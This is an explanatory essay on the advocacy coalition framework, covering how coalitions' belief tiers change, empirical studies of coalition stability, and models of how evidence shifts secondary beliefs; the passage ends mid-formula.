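# How advocacy coalitions change their secondary policy beliefs, and whether this shifts policy on contested technologies and catastrophic risks

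## What the advocacy coalition framework says about coalitions and their beliefs

The advocacy coalition framework is a theory of policymaking developed in the 1980s by the US political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith. It aims to explain why policy changes, or fails to change, in fields where people disagree for years about both values and facts. It focuses on advocacy coalitions rather than individual ministries, parties or lobbies. An advocacy coalition is a group of officials, politicians, campaigners, business representatives and researchers who share basic beliefs about a subject and work together for a decade or more to turn those beliefs into policy.

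Coalitions seldom abandon their basic beliefs. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected them to change, if at all, only their secondary beliefs, which concern narrower matters such as the rules of one program, the size of a budget, or the causes of pollution in one city. If opponents can persuade one another only on such details, any agreement they reach must be about details, even when the dispute is over technologies whose failure could kill a great many people.

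The framework has been widely used. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, counted 34 case studies published up to 1999 and at least 54 more since then, on subjects from nuclear power to domestic violence and sport. Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, reviewed it again after more than thirty years of application, criticism and revision.

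### Why Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith built it

In the 1970s and early 1980s, most American scholars divided policymaking into the stages of agenda setting, formulation, implementation and evaluation. In *From Policy Implementation to Policy Change*, Sabatier (2005) recalled abandoning this scheme for three reasons. It did not include a cause that moves a policy from one stage to the next. Its order was often wrong, since officials keep formulating policy while they implement a vague law, and evaluations of old programs put new items on the agenda. Scholars who used it also tended to study one major statute at a time, although in most fields many statutes interact and none dominates.

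Sabatier had also taken a side in a dispute about implementation. "Top-down" scholars began with a government's decision and asked how far officials and target groups complied with it. He and Daniel Mazmanian were in this camp, and in 1979 they listed six conditions for successful implementation, including clear objectives and a sound theory of cause and effect. Their "bottom-up" critics objected that this approach made everyone except the lawmakers look like an obstacle. These critics started with the people who dealt with a problem locally and traced their contacts upward, which revealed things a top-down scholar would probably have missed. In a study of the Netherlands, for instance, Hanf concluded that energy policy and fuel prices affected firms' control of air pollution more than the government's pollution programs did. But the bottom-up scholars took people's preferences and resources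 as given, and did not ask who had shaped the rules under which those people worked. Sabatier responded by starting with a problem and everyone engaged in it, as the critics did, while still examining how laws and economic conditions constrained those people, as top-down scholars did.

Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) add two more motives in *The advocacy coalition framework*. The framework's founders thought theories of policymaking gave too little weight to scientific and technical information, and they wanted a more realistic model of people than the rational actor of microeconomics. So one of the framework's original purposes was to find out when evidence changes the minds of people who have strong reasons to resist it.

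### Subsystems, and why the unit of time is a decade

Modern policymaking is so complex, in substance and in law, that people must specialise to have much influence on it. A policy subsystem consists of the people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one topic in one territory, such as water policy in California. An older tradition in American political science focused on an "iron triangle" of legislators, agencies and interest groups. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith added researchers and journalists who specialise in the topic, and judges who often intervene in it. Weible and Nohrstedt include anyone who tries to influence the subsystem's affairs. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) reviews literature that treats ordinary citizens who act for no organisation as supporters of a coalition rather than members.

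Researchers have to judge where one subsystem ends and another begins, and Sabatier and Weible advise them to follow the institutions that structure people's dealings with one another. Zafonte and Sabatier, for example, treated car pollution in the United States as a separate subsystem rather than as part of air pollution policy, because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, large specialised units in the federal and Californian agencies, different industry lobbies and a distinct community of researchers.

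Most of the framework's claims concern mature subsystems, whose participants have known the issue for a long time and whose agencies have specialised staff. In a nascent subsystem, the issue is new, no policy yet deals with it, and nobody is sure which level of government should act. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) expected beliefs there to be fluid and incoherent, because participants become experts only with time. They examined this in three Swiss cases: fracking, food waste and antimicrobial resistance. The framework's founders had much more settled subsystems in mind. In *Deep Core Advocacy Coalitions*, Weible, Crawford and colleagues concede that most of the theory rests on one textbook conflict, between rival coalitions in a mature subsystem in an advanced democracy.

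The long time span came from the implementation studies. Most of these had followed a program for four or five years, and Sabatier came to think this led them to judge programs failures too early. France's university institutes of technology and the American program of compensatory education both looked like failures at first, but they looked better after a decade in which their supporters had worked out what was wrong and tried to fix it. A short study misses that learning and leaves too little time for a policy's results to appear and for opponents to react to them.

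Over a decade, however, hundreds of people and organisations may pass through a subsystem, too many for a researcher to follow individually. Sabatier considered several ways of grouping them and chose to group them by their beliefs.

### Who belongs to a coalition, and what it has to work with

An advocacy coalition is a group whose members share basic beliefs about the subsystem's subject and coordinate their actions to a non-trivial degree. Coordination may be strong, as when allies draw up a plan and carry it out together, or weak, as when they watch what their allies do and adjust. A subsystem usually has between two and five coalitions, and often one of them dominates. Civil servants and scientists can be members too. Sabatier doubted that officials are neutral, and he cited a colleague's report that Swiss drug policy officials readily saw themselves as coalition members. Policy brokers,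 by contrast, are mainly concerned with limiting conflict and finding a workable settlement.

Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that the framework's founders had not justified their assumption that people who share beliefs will cooperate. Members may instead leave the work to others, since they gain either way. Sabatier and Weible answer that allies who think alike trust one another and so can cooperate with little effort, that weak coordination takes little effort anyway, and that members overrate their opponents' power and malice (the "devil shift") and therefore overrate the benefit of having allies. They admitted that nobody had yet tested these explanations, but they did have evidence that people with similar beliefs seek to coordinate. Weible had asked participants in a dispute over marine protected areas in California which organisations they sought to coordinate with, and their answers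 formed clusters that matched their basic beliefs.

How far a coalition gets depends on its resources as well as its convictions. Sabatier and Weible list six:

- formal legal authority, which a coalition has when its members or allies hold office as legislators, agency officials or judges
- public opinion
- information about the problem and about the costs and benefits of the remedies
- "mobilizable troops", meaning members of the public who will demonstrate, campaign and raise funds
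- money, which can buy several of the other resources
- skilful leadership

Information is one of the six resources. Coalitions use it to hold their members together, rebut opponents and win over decision-makers, and they sometimes distort it. When a new study reaches a subsystem, coalitions therefore use it first to argue their case, though it may later have other effects. Sabatier and Weible concede that measuring the six resources and adding them up had proved extraordinarily difficult.

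### How the people in a coalition think

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith took their model of the individual from social psychology. People can attend to and process only so much information, so they simplify. They filter it through the beliefs they already hold, screening out what does not fit. They also weigh losses more heavily than gains, so they remember defeats longer than victories. Together, these two tendencies cause a good deal of bitterness. Rival coalitions interpret the same report differently, and each takes the other's interpretation as a sign of bad faith.

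The framework does not assume that people are selfish, and leaves whether someone acts from self-interest or concern for others to be found out case by case. Sabatier and Weible also allow that some people judge an action by whether it follows the right rule, while others ask which action has the best consequences. Opponents who differ in this way start from different premises, which makes compromise even harder.

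Critics have questioned how the framework handles self-interest. Nohrstedt's 2005 study of Swedish nuclear policy found that politicians gave up some of their basic policy beliefs for party unity and votes. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, propose a separate category of "material beliefs" to cover such motives. This matters for studying belief change because a firm or party whose interests have shifted may announce a new position without having learned anything. Another gap in the framework is emotion. According to *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026), emotional ties often shape coalition membership before people's beliefs align, or independently of those beliefs.

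### Three tiers of belief

In the framework, a person's political beliefs form a hierarchy with three levels. Deep core beliefs apply to nearly every topic. They concern human nature, the ranking of values such as liberty and equality, and the proper scope of government and markets. People acquire most of them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply these commitments to a whole policy subsystem. They concern whose welfare counts, how serious the subsystem's problems are, what causes them, and how much government should do. Secondary beliefs cover only part of a subsystem, such as the detailed rules of a program or the severity of a problem in one locality.

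Sabatier and Weible illustrate the lower two tiers with land use around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. People involved in policy there split over whether to develop land or preserve it. This dispute belongs to the policy core because it spans the subsystem and has long divided the participants. Yet both sides might agree on a secondary matter, such as restricting building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. Sabatier and Weible present this agreement as a possibility, not a finding. Both sides could accept such a rule while still disagreeing about whether to build on flat ground.

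Beliefs in one tier do not follow strictly from beliefs in another. American conservatives generally prefer markets, but many of them support state-funded universities, and some accept a large role for government in controlling water pollution. Members of a coalition also do not agree on everything in the policy core. Sport and commercial fishers in California both opposed marine protected areas but disagreed about the causes of the problem, and the coalition split into two parts along that line.

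Some beliefs in each tier concern procedure, that is, who should decide and how.

| Tier | Reach | A belief about substance | A belief about procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Most policy topics | How to rank liberty and equality | Who should take part in government at all |
| Policy core | One whole subsystem | Whether to develop or preserve land in the Tahoe Basin | The proper roles of experts, officials and the public in that subsystem |
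| Secondary | Part of a subsystem | Whether to restrict building on steep, eroding slopes | How the public takes part under one statute |

Beliefs about procedure are thus not always easy to change. A coalition may readily accept a longer comment period under one law, but by the framework's logic, its conviction that elected politicians, not scientists, should settle such matters should be about as hard to shift as any other policy core belief. Scholars seem to have come late to this subject, judging by the title of a chapter on democracy and policy beliefs in the volume that Jenkins-Smith and Weible edited, "How Did We Miss This?"

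### Why secondary beliefs should change first

The framework's founders hypothesized that actors will give up secondary aspects of their belief systems before admitting weaknesses in the policy core. Secondary beliefs are narrower in scope, so changing them takes less evidence and requires persuading fewer people. Sabatier and Weible compare beliefs about the causes of air pollution in Los Angeles with beliefs about its causes in the United States as a whole. For Los Angeles, researchers need data on one region and must persuade the people who deal with it. For the whole country, they would need data from everywhere and would have to persuade far more people. The upper tiers of a belief system also consist largely of judgements about what is good or fair, which new information is less likely to change.

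Members of a coalition also agree less about secondary matters than about the policy core, and Sabatier thought they could change their minds on these matters fairly easily because they trust one another. He expected change across coalitions to be much harder. He estimated that the vast majority of policy debates concern the secondary aspects of a program, partly because people see no use in attacking an opponent's core beliefs. *Questions of How, Not if* (2025), on agricultural policy, argues that researchers who study coalitions have paid more attention to whether a policy will pass than to the fights over how to carry it out.

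These arguments rest on plausibility and have gaps. Narrow scope makes evidence easier to gather, but it does not make people care less; a fishing town may fight harder over its own harbour than over national fisheries policy. The reasoning also becomes circular if a researcher labels a belief secondary because it changed, since the hypothesis then cannot fail. Keith Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, is more critical and finds most of the framework's hypotheses relatively trivial and lacking in empirical confirmation. The charge of triviality applies least to studies that sort beliefs into tiers before checking which have changed.

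### Four paths to policy change

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith treated policies as beliefs put into practice, so they classified policy changes the way they classified beliefs. A major change alters the basic direction of policy in a subsystem, and a minor one alters its secondary aspects. At first they held that major change requires a shock from outside the subsystem. Later revisions added other paths to major change, and Sabatier and Weible name four in total.

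Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in thought or intention that comes from experience or new information. It mostly affects secondary beliefs, so it produces minor change. An external shock starts outside the subsystem. The Iranian revolution of 1979, for example, affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. An internal shock, such as the Santa Barbara oil spill, exposes a failure within the subsystem and makes the dominant coalition doubt its beliefs. Coalitions can also negotiate an agreement when they all find the status quo unacceptable, as those at Lake Tahoe did in the 1980s after decades of fighting.

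### Secondary to what?

A belief is secondary when it covers only part of a subsystem. But subsystems are nested inside one another. Sabatier and Weible note that California water policy has its own agencies, interest groups and research institutions, as does water policy in Los Angeles and in Modesto. International treaties add a higher level, which usually has little authority over the levels below.

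A belief about what causes the smog in Los Angeles is secondary in the national subsystem for air pollution, but in a Los Angeles subsystem it belongs to the policy core because it spans the whole field. The framework therefore predicts that the same belief, with the same evidence for it, will change fairly easily in the national subsystem and hardly at all in the local one. Both predictions may be right, for different people. An official in Washington loses little by revising a view about Los Angeles, while a local campaigner may have spent twenty years defending it. A researcher who reports that a secondary belief has changed therefore needs to say in which subsystem it was secondary, and for whom.

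Some scholars, such as Wesche and colleagues, instead define secondary beliefs by their content, as beliefs about the instruments for reaching a policy goal. The two definitions often pick out the same beliefs, but a ban on a technology is an instrument that can cover an entire subsystem. Sabatier and Weible place the dispute over expanding or prohibiting oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in the policy core. In their study of fracking in the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel, Ingold and colleagues list a moratorium and an outright ban as secondary aspects, along with water quality controls and compensation for local communities, though they acknowledge that the boundaries between the tiers can be hard to set. A coalition that moved from demanding a ban to accepting regulated drilling would therefore have changed a policy core belief by Sabatier and Weible's definition, but only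 a secondary belief by that of Ingold and colleagues.

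## How stable coalition beliefs are when researchers track them

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that secondary beliefs would change before policy core beliefs. Testing this requires measuring the same beliefs in the same people at least twice and ruling out other reasons the measurements might differ. Few researchers have done this. Most applications of the framework are qualitative case studies, and many of the quantitative ones examine a subsystem at a single point in time.

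### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers have traditionally tracked beliefs by coding public statements. They collect testimony from legislative hearings, replies to government consultations or press releases, and record which positions each speaker supports. These archives go back decades, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. But a witness trying to win an argument at a hearing may state a position without believing it. *Policy making and collective action* (Schlager, 1995) lists twelve hypotheses from the framework's founders. One is that leaders of "purposive" groups, which exist for a cause, have less freedom in what they say than leaders of "material" groups, which exist for their members' economic interests. If so, an oil company may soften its testimony when the politics change, even if nobody there has changed their mind. An environmental group may keep repeating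 a position that its staff have begun to doubt, because its donors expect it.

Surveys let researchers choose the questions and ask them in confidence, but their main problem is random error. Suppose a hundred people with moderate views answer one question on a five-point scale. None of them ever changes their mind, but each has a one-in-five chance, every time, of ticking a neighbouring box by mistake. If they take the survey twice, about 34 will give two different answers, and an analyst who ignores random error will report that a third of the group has learned something. A third wave helps, because a real change should last while a mistake usually reverses. Even then, about 15 people in this example would still appear to have learned something, because they would give one answer in the first wave and the same different answer in both later waves. Averaging several questions about the same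 belief reduces the error further.

Turnover can also be mistaken for belief change. If a coalition's moderates retire and people with firmer views replace them, its average position hardens although no individual has changed their mind. Pechmann and Hinkel conclude from German munitions policy that rival groups may start to collaborate because old coalitions dissolve and new actors arrive, as well as because their beliefs converge. The problem is harder to see in surveys of organisations, where one official may answer for a ministry in 2005 and another in 2022.

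Turnover can also hide changes in belief. Researchers often sort people into coalitions by their beliefs, so anyone who changes sides drops out of one coalition's average and enters the other's, and both coalitions look as stable as before. To detect these changes, a researcher has to follow named individuals or organisations and count how many switch coalitions.

Researchers also collect network data, which record who works with whom. They ask each organisation to name its partners, calculate how similar each pair's beliefs are, and test whether similar pairs are more likely to be partners. Researchers cannot tell from one such survey whether organisations choose partners who agree with them or come to agree with the partners they already have.

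### What the long studies found

*Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems* (Jenkins-Smith, St. Clair and Woods, 1991), one of the earliest long-run tests, used congressional hearings on offshore oil to examine the stability of coalitions and defection from them. In a related 1993 study, summarised by Schlager, Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair covered offshore oil leasing from 1969 to 1986. They found two stable and directly opposed coalitions, environmental groups and oil companies, which disagreed about leasing, environmental regulation and the proper role of coastal states. Federal agencies held positions between the two and moved toward the environmentalists at some times and the companies at others.

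The agencies' changes in position coincided with the oil crises of 1973–74 and 1979–80 and with Jimmy Carter's presidency, so they are hard to interpret as learning. An energy crisis or a new president changes what a department's political superiors want, and officials would testify to the new line whether or not they believed it.

Other scholars had found alliances that formed and broke up quickly. Zafonte and Sabatier (2004), in *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, suggested that the results conflicted because hardly anyone had followed a conflict systematically over a long period, and because most scholars had not separated disputes over fundamental interests from disputes over secondary ones. They drew that distinction in their own study of American car pollution control from 1963 to 1989. A carmaker, for example, might side with regulators over the date of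 one deadline and still oppose them on whether government should set emission limits at all. A researcher who counted only the vote on the deadline would mistake a disagreement over a detail for the breakup of a coalition.

Researchers also learn little from testimony about whether people with a steady position are growing more or less sure of it. Weible, Olofsson and Heikkila (2023) surveyed participants in Colorado's oil and gas conflict three times. Most beliefs stayed the same. When people did learn something, they usually became more certain of the view they already held and rarely changed it.

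An ordinary agreement scale can easily miss reinforcement, because a respondent who strongly agreed in the first wave cannot choose a stronger answer in the second. The Colorado surveys of 2015 and 2017 included direct questions about how far participants had changed or reinforced their beliefs. The answers depend on how well people remember their earlier views, and probably also on pride, since a veteran campaigner may find it easier to report having been right all along. The true amount of change could therefore be somewhat higher than reported. Even so, the answers count against the hope that more information will bring opponents together, since everyone in a subsystem may be learning while the two sides move further apart. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* (2025) describes a mechanism that would have this effect. Participants in a debate adopt beliefs from their allies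 and occasionally try out more distant ones, but contact with opponents can also repel them and harden their existing beliefs.

Coalitions can remain stable without their members holding uniform beliefs. Markard (2015) found that Swiss energy coalitions remained largely stable after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, while beliefs became more varied. Both this case and the offshore oil case fit the founders' expectation that allies and opponents stay much the same for a decade or so when core beliefs are in dispute. But that expectation only covers who sides with whom, and people can revise many of their opinions while keeping the same allies.

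Coalitions do change over longer periods, for reasons scholars do not understand well. Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt propose in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change* that earlier policy decisions may be among the causes. A subsidy, for instance, could create an industry that later joins the coalition defending the subsidy, which would strengthen the coalition without persuading anyone to change their beliefs.

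### Do secondary beliefs give way first?

The founders' hypothesis is that secondary beliefs change before core beliefs, not just more often. To test this, a researcher needs to sort the beliefs into tiers first, then measure both tiers at several dates.

Scholars disagree about which beliefs are policy core and which are secondary, and Karimo, Wagner and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration*. Leach and Sabatier measured policy core beliefs by asking people to rate the seriousness of 13 problems, while Henry, Lubell and McCoy classed beliefs about the severity of a region's problems as secondary. If people in both subsystems came to think their problems less serious, Leach and Sabatier would have evidence against the hypothesis and Henry, Lubell and McCoy would have evidence for it, so combining results across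 studies is risky.

A case from Colorado fits the founders' expectation. In 2011 the state adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose the chemicals they use in hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which breaks underground rock with pressurised fluid to release oil and gas. Heikkila, Pierce and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding a Period of Policy Change*, coded documents that organisations published during the rulemaking. Industry and environmental groups diverged in their beliefs about fracking itself and in their choice of heroes, victims and villains, but their beliefs partly converged on the narrower issue of disclosure.

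It is less clear how much of this was a change of mind. In their interviews, Heikkila and colleagues found signs that learning contributed, along with timing, skilful individuals who pushed the policy, and a negotiated agreement. An industry group that has agreed to disclose its chemicals has good reason to praise disclosure in public, so its published documents may reflect the deal rather than what its staff now think.

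The clearest contrary case is in *Advocacy coalitions and pharmacy policy in Denmark* (Larsen, Vrangbæk and Traulsen, 2006), which used documents and interviews to study the policy process behind a reform of the country's medicine distribution from 1996 to 2001. One coalition wanted the state to control pharmacies, and the other wanted full liberalisation. Over these five years, the participants generally moved from favouring a market-oriented reform to being more sceptical of one. This was a shift in the policy core, because how far to leave pharmacies to the market is a question that spans the whole subsystem. The shift took half of the framework's minimum period for observing such changes.

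Larsen and colleagues give two causes. As the discussion became more specific, technical matters began to influence the participants. Established norms also led politicians to take pharmacy professionals' concerns seriously, which gave legitimacy to a solution that left regulation much as it was. Only the technical discussion looks like learning from information. Following the norms is closer to deference, and a politician who defers to pharmacists may not have changed any belief about markets. Still, the technical discussion is a problem for the hypothesis. According to the founders, arguments about detail leave core beliefs unchanged, because people can adjust the details instead. In Denmark, the details seem to have made a general commitment to the market look less attractive.

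Research on Swiss climate policy suggests another way that secondary matters could change core beliefs. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, combined surveys of the same subsystem from 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2021–22 with replies to public consultations in 2004, 2009 and 2022. They then modelled how the networks of shared beliefs and coordination affected each other. Actors who shared beliefs coordinated, whether those beliefs were core or secondary, and coordination made their policy core beliefs more alike. Kammerer and Ingold suggest that years of negotiating over secondary aspects might bring actors together and so align their core beliefs. The last step is their interpretation, and many other influences could have acted in the more than ten years between the last two surveys.

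The evidence still supports the modest version of the hypothesis, that core beliefs are hard to shift and rivals agree more easily on narrower matters. There is much less evidence for a strict ordering of beliefs by stability. Repeated surveys of the same conflict are the best way to test that ordering, but they are scarce. Lake Tahoe was surveyed in 1984 and 2001, though those surveys mainly provide evidence about learning between opponents.

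### Which beliefs hold a coalition together

If some beliefs bind allies together, they should be the hardest to give up, since a member who abandons them risks losing the alliance too. In the framework, these are usually the policy core beliefs. Deep core beliefs are too general to guide people's choice of allies on issues such as fisheries or pensions, and secondary beliefs are too specific.

Karimo and colleagues argue instead that organisations look for allies when they see opposition, so the beliefs that matter are those that divide the subsystem at the time. They tested this with surveys, conducted between 2010 and 2016, of 753 organisations involved in national climate policy in 11 countries. Each organisation named its long-term partners and rated its agreement with between 30 and 67 statements, depending on the country. For each country, the researchers classed the ten statements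 with the most varied answers as divisive beliefs. They then compared how well three kinds of agreement predicted a partnership, after controlling for factors such as an organisation's perceived influence and the tendency of partners to share other partners.

| Agreement on | Predicts collaboration in | Has the largest estimated effect in | Gives the best-fitting model in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive beliefs | 10 of 11 countries | 5 | 6 |
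| Normative and empirical beliefs (close to the policy core) | 10 of 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy instruments | 8 of 11 | 2 | 3 |

In the remaining two countries, Australia and Ireland, two kinds of agreement had practically equal effects. The largest effect was in Japan, where the estimates imply that, other things being equal, the odds of collaborating were about 15 times as high for the two organisations most alike in their divisive beliefs as for the two least alike. The ratio was about six for normative and empirical beliefs.

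Some of this advantage comes from the design. A statement that everyone accepts cannot distinguish partners from non-partners, so choosing the statements with the widest spread of answers was bound to improve prediction. The three measures also overlap, because the ten divisive statements in each country were drawn from the other two categories, and the differences in fit within a country were small. Response rates ranged from 91 percent in Ireland to 45 percent in Australia. Seven of the ten most influential Australian organisations did not respond, but excluding Australia hardly changes the results.

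Almost none of the organisations disputed that climate change is happening or that human activity drives it. But whether expanding nuclear power is a sensible response was among the most divisive questions in nine of the 11 countries. The exceptions were Germany, which had decided to phase out nuclear power the year before the survey, and Portugal, which has no reactors. Many scholars would class support for nuclear power as a secondary belief because it concerns a policy instrument. Yet organisations may be choosing their allies by it. Where they do, there is little reason to expect evidence to change the belief easily, however researchers classify it.

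Members of the same coalition also differ in how they express its beliefs. In *How policy beliefs shape advocacy coalitions in energy policy*, Nam describes a study of conflicts over offshore wind that measured the range of beliefs each actor expressed in public and how intensely they expressed them. Both varied within a coalition according to the type of organisation an actor belonged to. Nam measures what people express and does not try to infer their private beliefs, which avoids one of the difficulties with coded testimony. But the finding makes it harder to track beliefs over time. If trade associations and campaign groups differ in the range and intensity of the beliefs they express, a coalition that recruits more of one than of the other will appear to have changed its beliefs.

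Some coalitions have little in common. Opponents of a wind farm off Maryland's Eastern Shore have built a robust coalition around the view that the project should not go ahead, although their reasons differ and in some cases contradict one another. It is doubtful whether they count as an advocacy coalition, because the framework's definition requires shared policy core beliefs.

### Schlager's objection

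Schlager objected that shared beliefs alone do not explain cooperation, and used the offshore oil study as an example. Coalitions in that study were defined by their members' similar stated beliefs, and nothing in it showed the members acting together. Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair attributed the federal agencies' change of position to oil shocks and a presidential election, not to anything the coalitions did.

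Schlager argued that potential allies face a series of bargaining problems. They have to agree on what the problem is and which policy to seek, although any policy will benefit some of them more than others. To run a common campaign, they must also divide its costs and make sure that nobody leaves the work to the rest. Schlager drew on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how people who share a resource govern it themselves, and derived conditions under which coalitions should form and last. People who share beliefs are more likely to cooperate if they deal with one another repeatedly, can get information easily, and expect the policy to treat each of them fairly. Their coalition is more likely to persist if those who gain most from it are members, if members' benefits are related to their contributions, and if members monitor one another.

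Sabatier and Weible's reply, which appeals to trust among allies and fear of opponents, partly addresses this. Karimo and colleagues add some support for the idea that opposition motivates coordination, but much of what they found is also consistent with Schlager's argument. In all 11 countries, organisations were drawn to partners they thought influential, and organisations that shared a partner tended to work together. In nine countries, they also tended to reciprocate collaboration. Repeated dealings and useful allies therefore seem to matter alongside agreement. According to Kammerer and Ingold, earlier research found that shared beliefs drive coordination most where conflict is high, while hierarchy and power matter more in collaborative settings.

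Over almost two decades, Swiss actors chose partners who shared their beliefs, and they also came to share their partners' beliefs. Some of the agreement that the founders used to explain coalitions may therefore result from working in one. This may also help explain why beliefs look so stable in long studies, since a member who starts to have doubts still works with people who have none. The same process could in principle reduce divisions in a subsystem if enough people worked with their opponents, but Kammerer and Ingold note that researchers have so far found little evidence of subsystems merging into a single coalition.

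## How evidence changes a secondary belief

People who work with like-minded allies still come across new evidence, such as a program evaluation or a rival's estimate of what a rule will cost. Before it can change their minds, they have to notice it, decide whether to trust its source, and weigh it against what they already think. Even then, they may use it only to win an argument.

Existing beliefs can filter the evidence at each of these steps. Weible and Nohrstedt trace the founders' idea of such filters to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, meaning decision-making with limited time and attention. Filtering is often sensible. An official who receives forty reports a month can't read them all, and can reasonably start with authors who have been right before. But the official's beliefs also influence which authors seem to have been right. People's jobs also affect how they take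 in evidence. Witting, in *Insights from 'policy learning' on how to enhance the use of evidence*, points out that a novice and a scientist learn about a specialist issue differently, so each needs the evidence in a different form.

### Who notices the evidence

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about two million policy documents that American think tanks and government bodies produced between 1998 and 2021. Congressional committees drew more on left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and more on right-leaning ones under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. An official who relies on such networks may never see a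 study that would have persuaded them.

Documents that cited scientific research, especially high-impact research, were less segregated by ideology. This held across policy areas, but it is only a correlation. Research may make a document credible to the other side, or analysts may cite more research when a question is already less divisive. A citation also doesn't show that anyone believed the document, since people also cite reports to rebut them.

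Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy, and they varied whether the message offered expert information or a narrative. The narratives engaged legislators about as well as the expert information did, even on such a technical subject. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by actions such as clicking on a link, so their experiment tested whether the messages got legislators' attention, not whether they changed legislators' beliefs.

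### Who trusts it

Few readers can check a study's methods, so most judge the people behind it. *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems* (Weible, 2008) reviewed how experts fit into coalitions. The public tends to see science as neutral, which makes experts valuable allies. Experts also have a reason to join a coalition, because people may otherwise ignore their work in a heated conflict. But an expert who becomes one coalition's central ally also becomes a central opponent of the other, whose members then trust the expert less.

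Experts from the same discipline tend to study the same parts of a problem and make similar arguments about cause and effect. Weible expects coalitions to listen more to experts whose approach supports their existing beliefs. For example, a coalition that blames pollution on badly designed incentives may find economists more convincing than toxicologists without comparing the quality of their work.

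In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that stating the uncertainty of evidence made people trust it more when it conflicted with their beliefs, but less when it matched them. The pattern held across topics and among people with opposing beliefs. This gives a coalition a trade-off, since the caveats that might win over opponents will make its own supporters trust the evidence less.

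### Weighing a study against a prior belief

Nowlin (2021), in *Policy Learning and Information Processing*, combined the framework's idea of policy-oriented learning with a Bayesian model, in which a person updates a prior belief with information to form a posterior belief. How far the belief moves depends on how strongly the person held the prior and how much weight they give the information. Nowlin counts the change as learning only if the belief moves in the direction of the information.

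A simple version with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose an analyst at a trade association expects a safety rule to cost 8 units a year, and holds this belief with a precision of 4. Precision is one divided by the variance, so the standard deviation is half a unit and the analyst is about 95 percent sure that the cost lies between 7 and 9. University economists then publish an estimate of 2, also with a precision of 4. Let *w* be the analyst's trust in the economists, from 0 for none to 1 for full trust. The analyst's new estimate is an average of the two figures, weighted by precision, with the economists' precision multiplied by *w*:

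posterior = (4 × 8 + *w* × 4 × 2) / (4 + 4*w*)

An opponent at an environmental group already expected a cost of 2, with the same precision, and trusts the economists fully. The opponent's estimate therefore stays at 2.

| Analyst's trust in the economists (*w*) | Analyst's new estimate | Opponent's estimate | Gap (6 before the study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 2 | 4.8 |
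| 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

With full trust, the study halves the disagreement. With a quarter of that trust, it removes only a fifth of it.

The opponent's estimate has not changed, but its precision has doubled from 4 to 8. By Nowlin's criterion, the opponent has learned nothing. But *Policy learning and policy change* (Moyson, Scholten and Weible, 2017) describes actors both revising and strengthening their beliefs, which would include the opponent's increased confidence. Participants in the Colorado oil and gas surveys reported this kind of reinforcement more often than any other kind of learning.

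It is hard to tell from someone's final estimate whether they treated the evidence fairly. If the economists' study had been weaker, with a precision of 1, an analyst who trusted them fully would also have moved from 8 to 6.8. The same move could therefore mean that the analyst distrusts the economists or has correctly judged their study to be weak. The final estimate also depends on how firmly the analyst held the original belief. If its precision had been 1 instead of 4, a quarter of full trust would have been enough to lower the estimate to 5. If people hold their secondary beliefs less firmly than their policy core beliefs, this would explain why a study they half distrust can change their secondary beliefs while barely affecting their policy core beliefs.

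Evidence can also accumulate. If four independent groups each published an estimate of 2, and the analyst gave each a quarter of full trust, the analyst's estimate would again fall to 5. Weible draws on Carol Weiss's earlier argument that a single study seldom has much effect, but research builds up like sediment and gradually alters beliefs. The arithmetic supports this only if the analyst still has some trust in the groups and the studies are independent, so four reports that reuse the same data should not count as four.

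Oddly, the simple model makes the analyst more certain after reading any study with *w* above zero. Yet the economists' figure lies far outside the range the analyst thought likely, and vice versa. A thoughtful person would suspect an error in one of the two figures and might well become less certain of both. Someone whose best guess is still 8, but who would no longer be surprised by a cost of 4, has changed in a way that a survey of best guesses would not detect. Such a person may be open to the next study, or to a bargain, long before their stated position changes. Nowlin took up this subject in a 2024 article on policy beliefs, belief uncertainty and policy learning.

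### When one belief depends on others

The analyst's belief about cost also stands alone in this example, whereas most beliefs are tied to others. Dalege and van der Does (2021), in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs*, modelled these ties for beliefs about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines. They surveyed 979 Americans four times over three waves, with about a month between the first wave and the last. In the second wave, participants read material on safety that quoted reports from the US National Academies of Sciences.

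Dalege and van der Does scored each belief from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and estimated the strength and direction of the link between each pair. They then calculated the inconsistency, or dissonance, of a belief as

*H<sub>i</sub>* = −Σ *ω<sub>ij</sub>* *b<sub>i</sub>* *b<sub>j</sub>*

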